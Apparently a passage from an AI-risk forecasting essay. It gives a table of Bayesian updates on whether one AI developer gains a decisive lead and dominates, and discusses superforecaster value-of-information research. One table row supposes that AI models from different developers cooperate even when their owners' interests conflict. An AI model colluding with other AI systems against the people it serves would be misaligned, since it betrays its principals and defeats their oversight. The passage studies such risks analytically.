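| Observation | Factor it changes | Likelihood ratio | Factor before and after | Lead or likeness | Sufficient lead | Leader dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | 58% | 40% | 24% |
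| Agents complete 90% of short research tasks by mid-2027 | Takeoff is fast | 3 | 33% to 60% | 69% | 56% | 34% |
| The major powers sign and enforce a deal to slow development | Takeoff is fast | 1/3 | 33% to 14% | 50% | 29% | 17% |
| Rivals keep matching new models within two months as progress speeds up | Sufficient lead, if takeoff is fast | 1/2 | 80% to 67% | 55% | 36% | 21% |
| Different developers' models cooperate even when their owners' interests conflict | AIs are alike enough, if nobody has a lead | 2 | 30% to 46% | 68% | 40% | 24% |
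| Most organisations start fixing serious software flaws within days | Leader acts and succeeds | 1/2 | 60% to 43% | 58% | 40% | 17% |

Faster patching should change a forecast of domination but not a forecast of a sufficient lead. Evidence that models cooperate changes only the forecast of the first event. The current near-tie between the leading American developers is mainly evidence about who will have a lead. It should move a forecast less than the third observation would, because it hasn't yet lasted through a takeoff.

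Research on forecasting suggests that a single observation will rarely move the estimate far. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people about which events would most change their views on AI risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would shift their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. The most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether AI systems would do things like freeze many people's assets or keep them from voting. On average, its answer was only 3.55% as informative as learning whether extinction would happen.

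The worked update shows why such figures are small. Learning whether agents reach 90% would reduce the expected Brier score of a forecast about takeoff speed by 16%. It would reduce the expected score of a forecast about whether a leader dominates by only about 2.5%, because that also depends on things other than takeoff speed.
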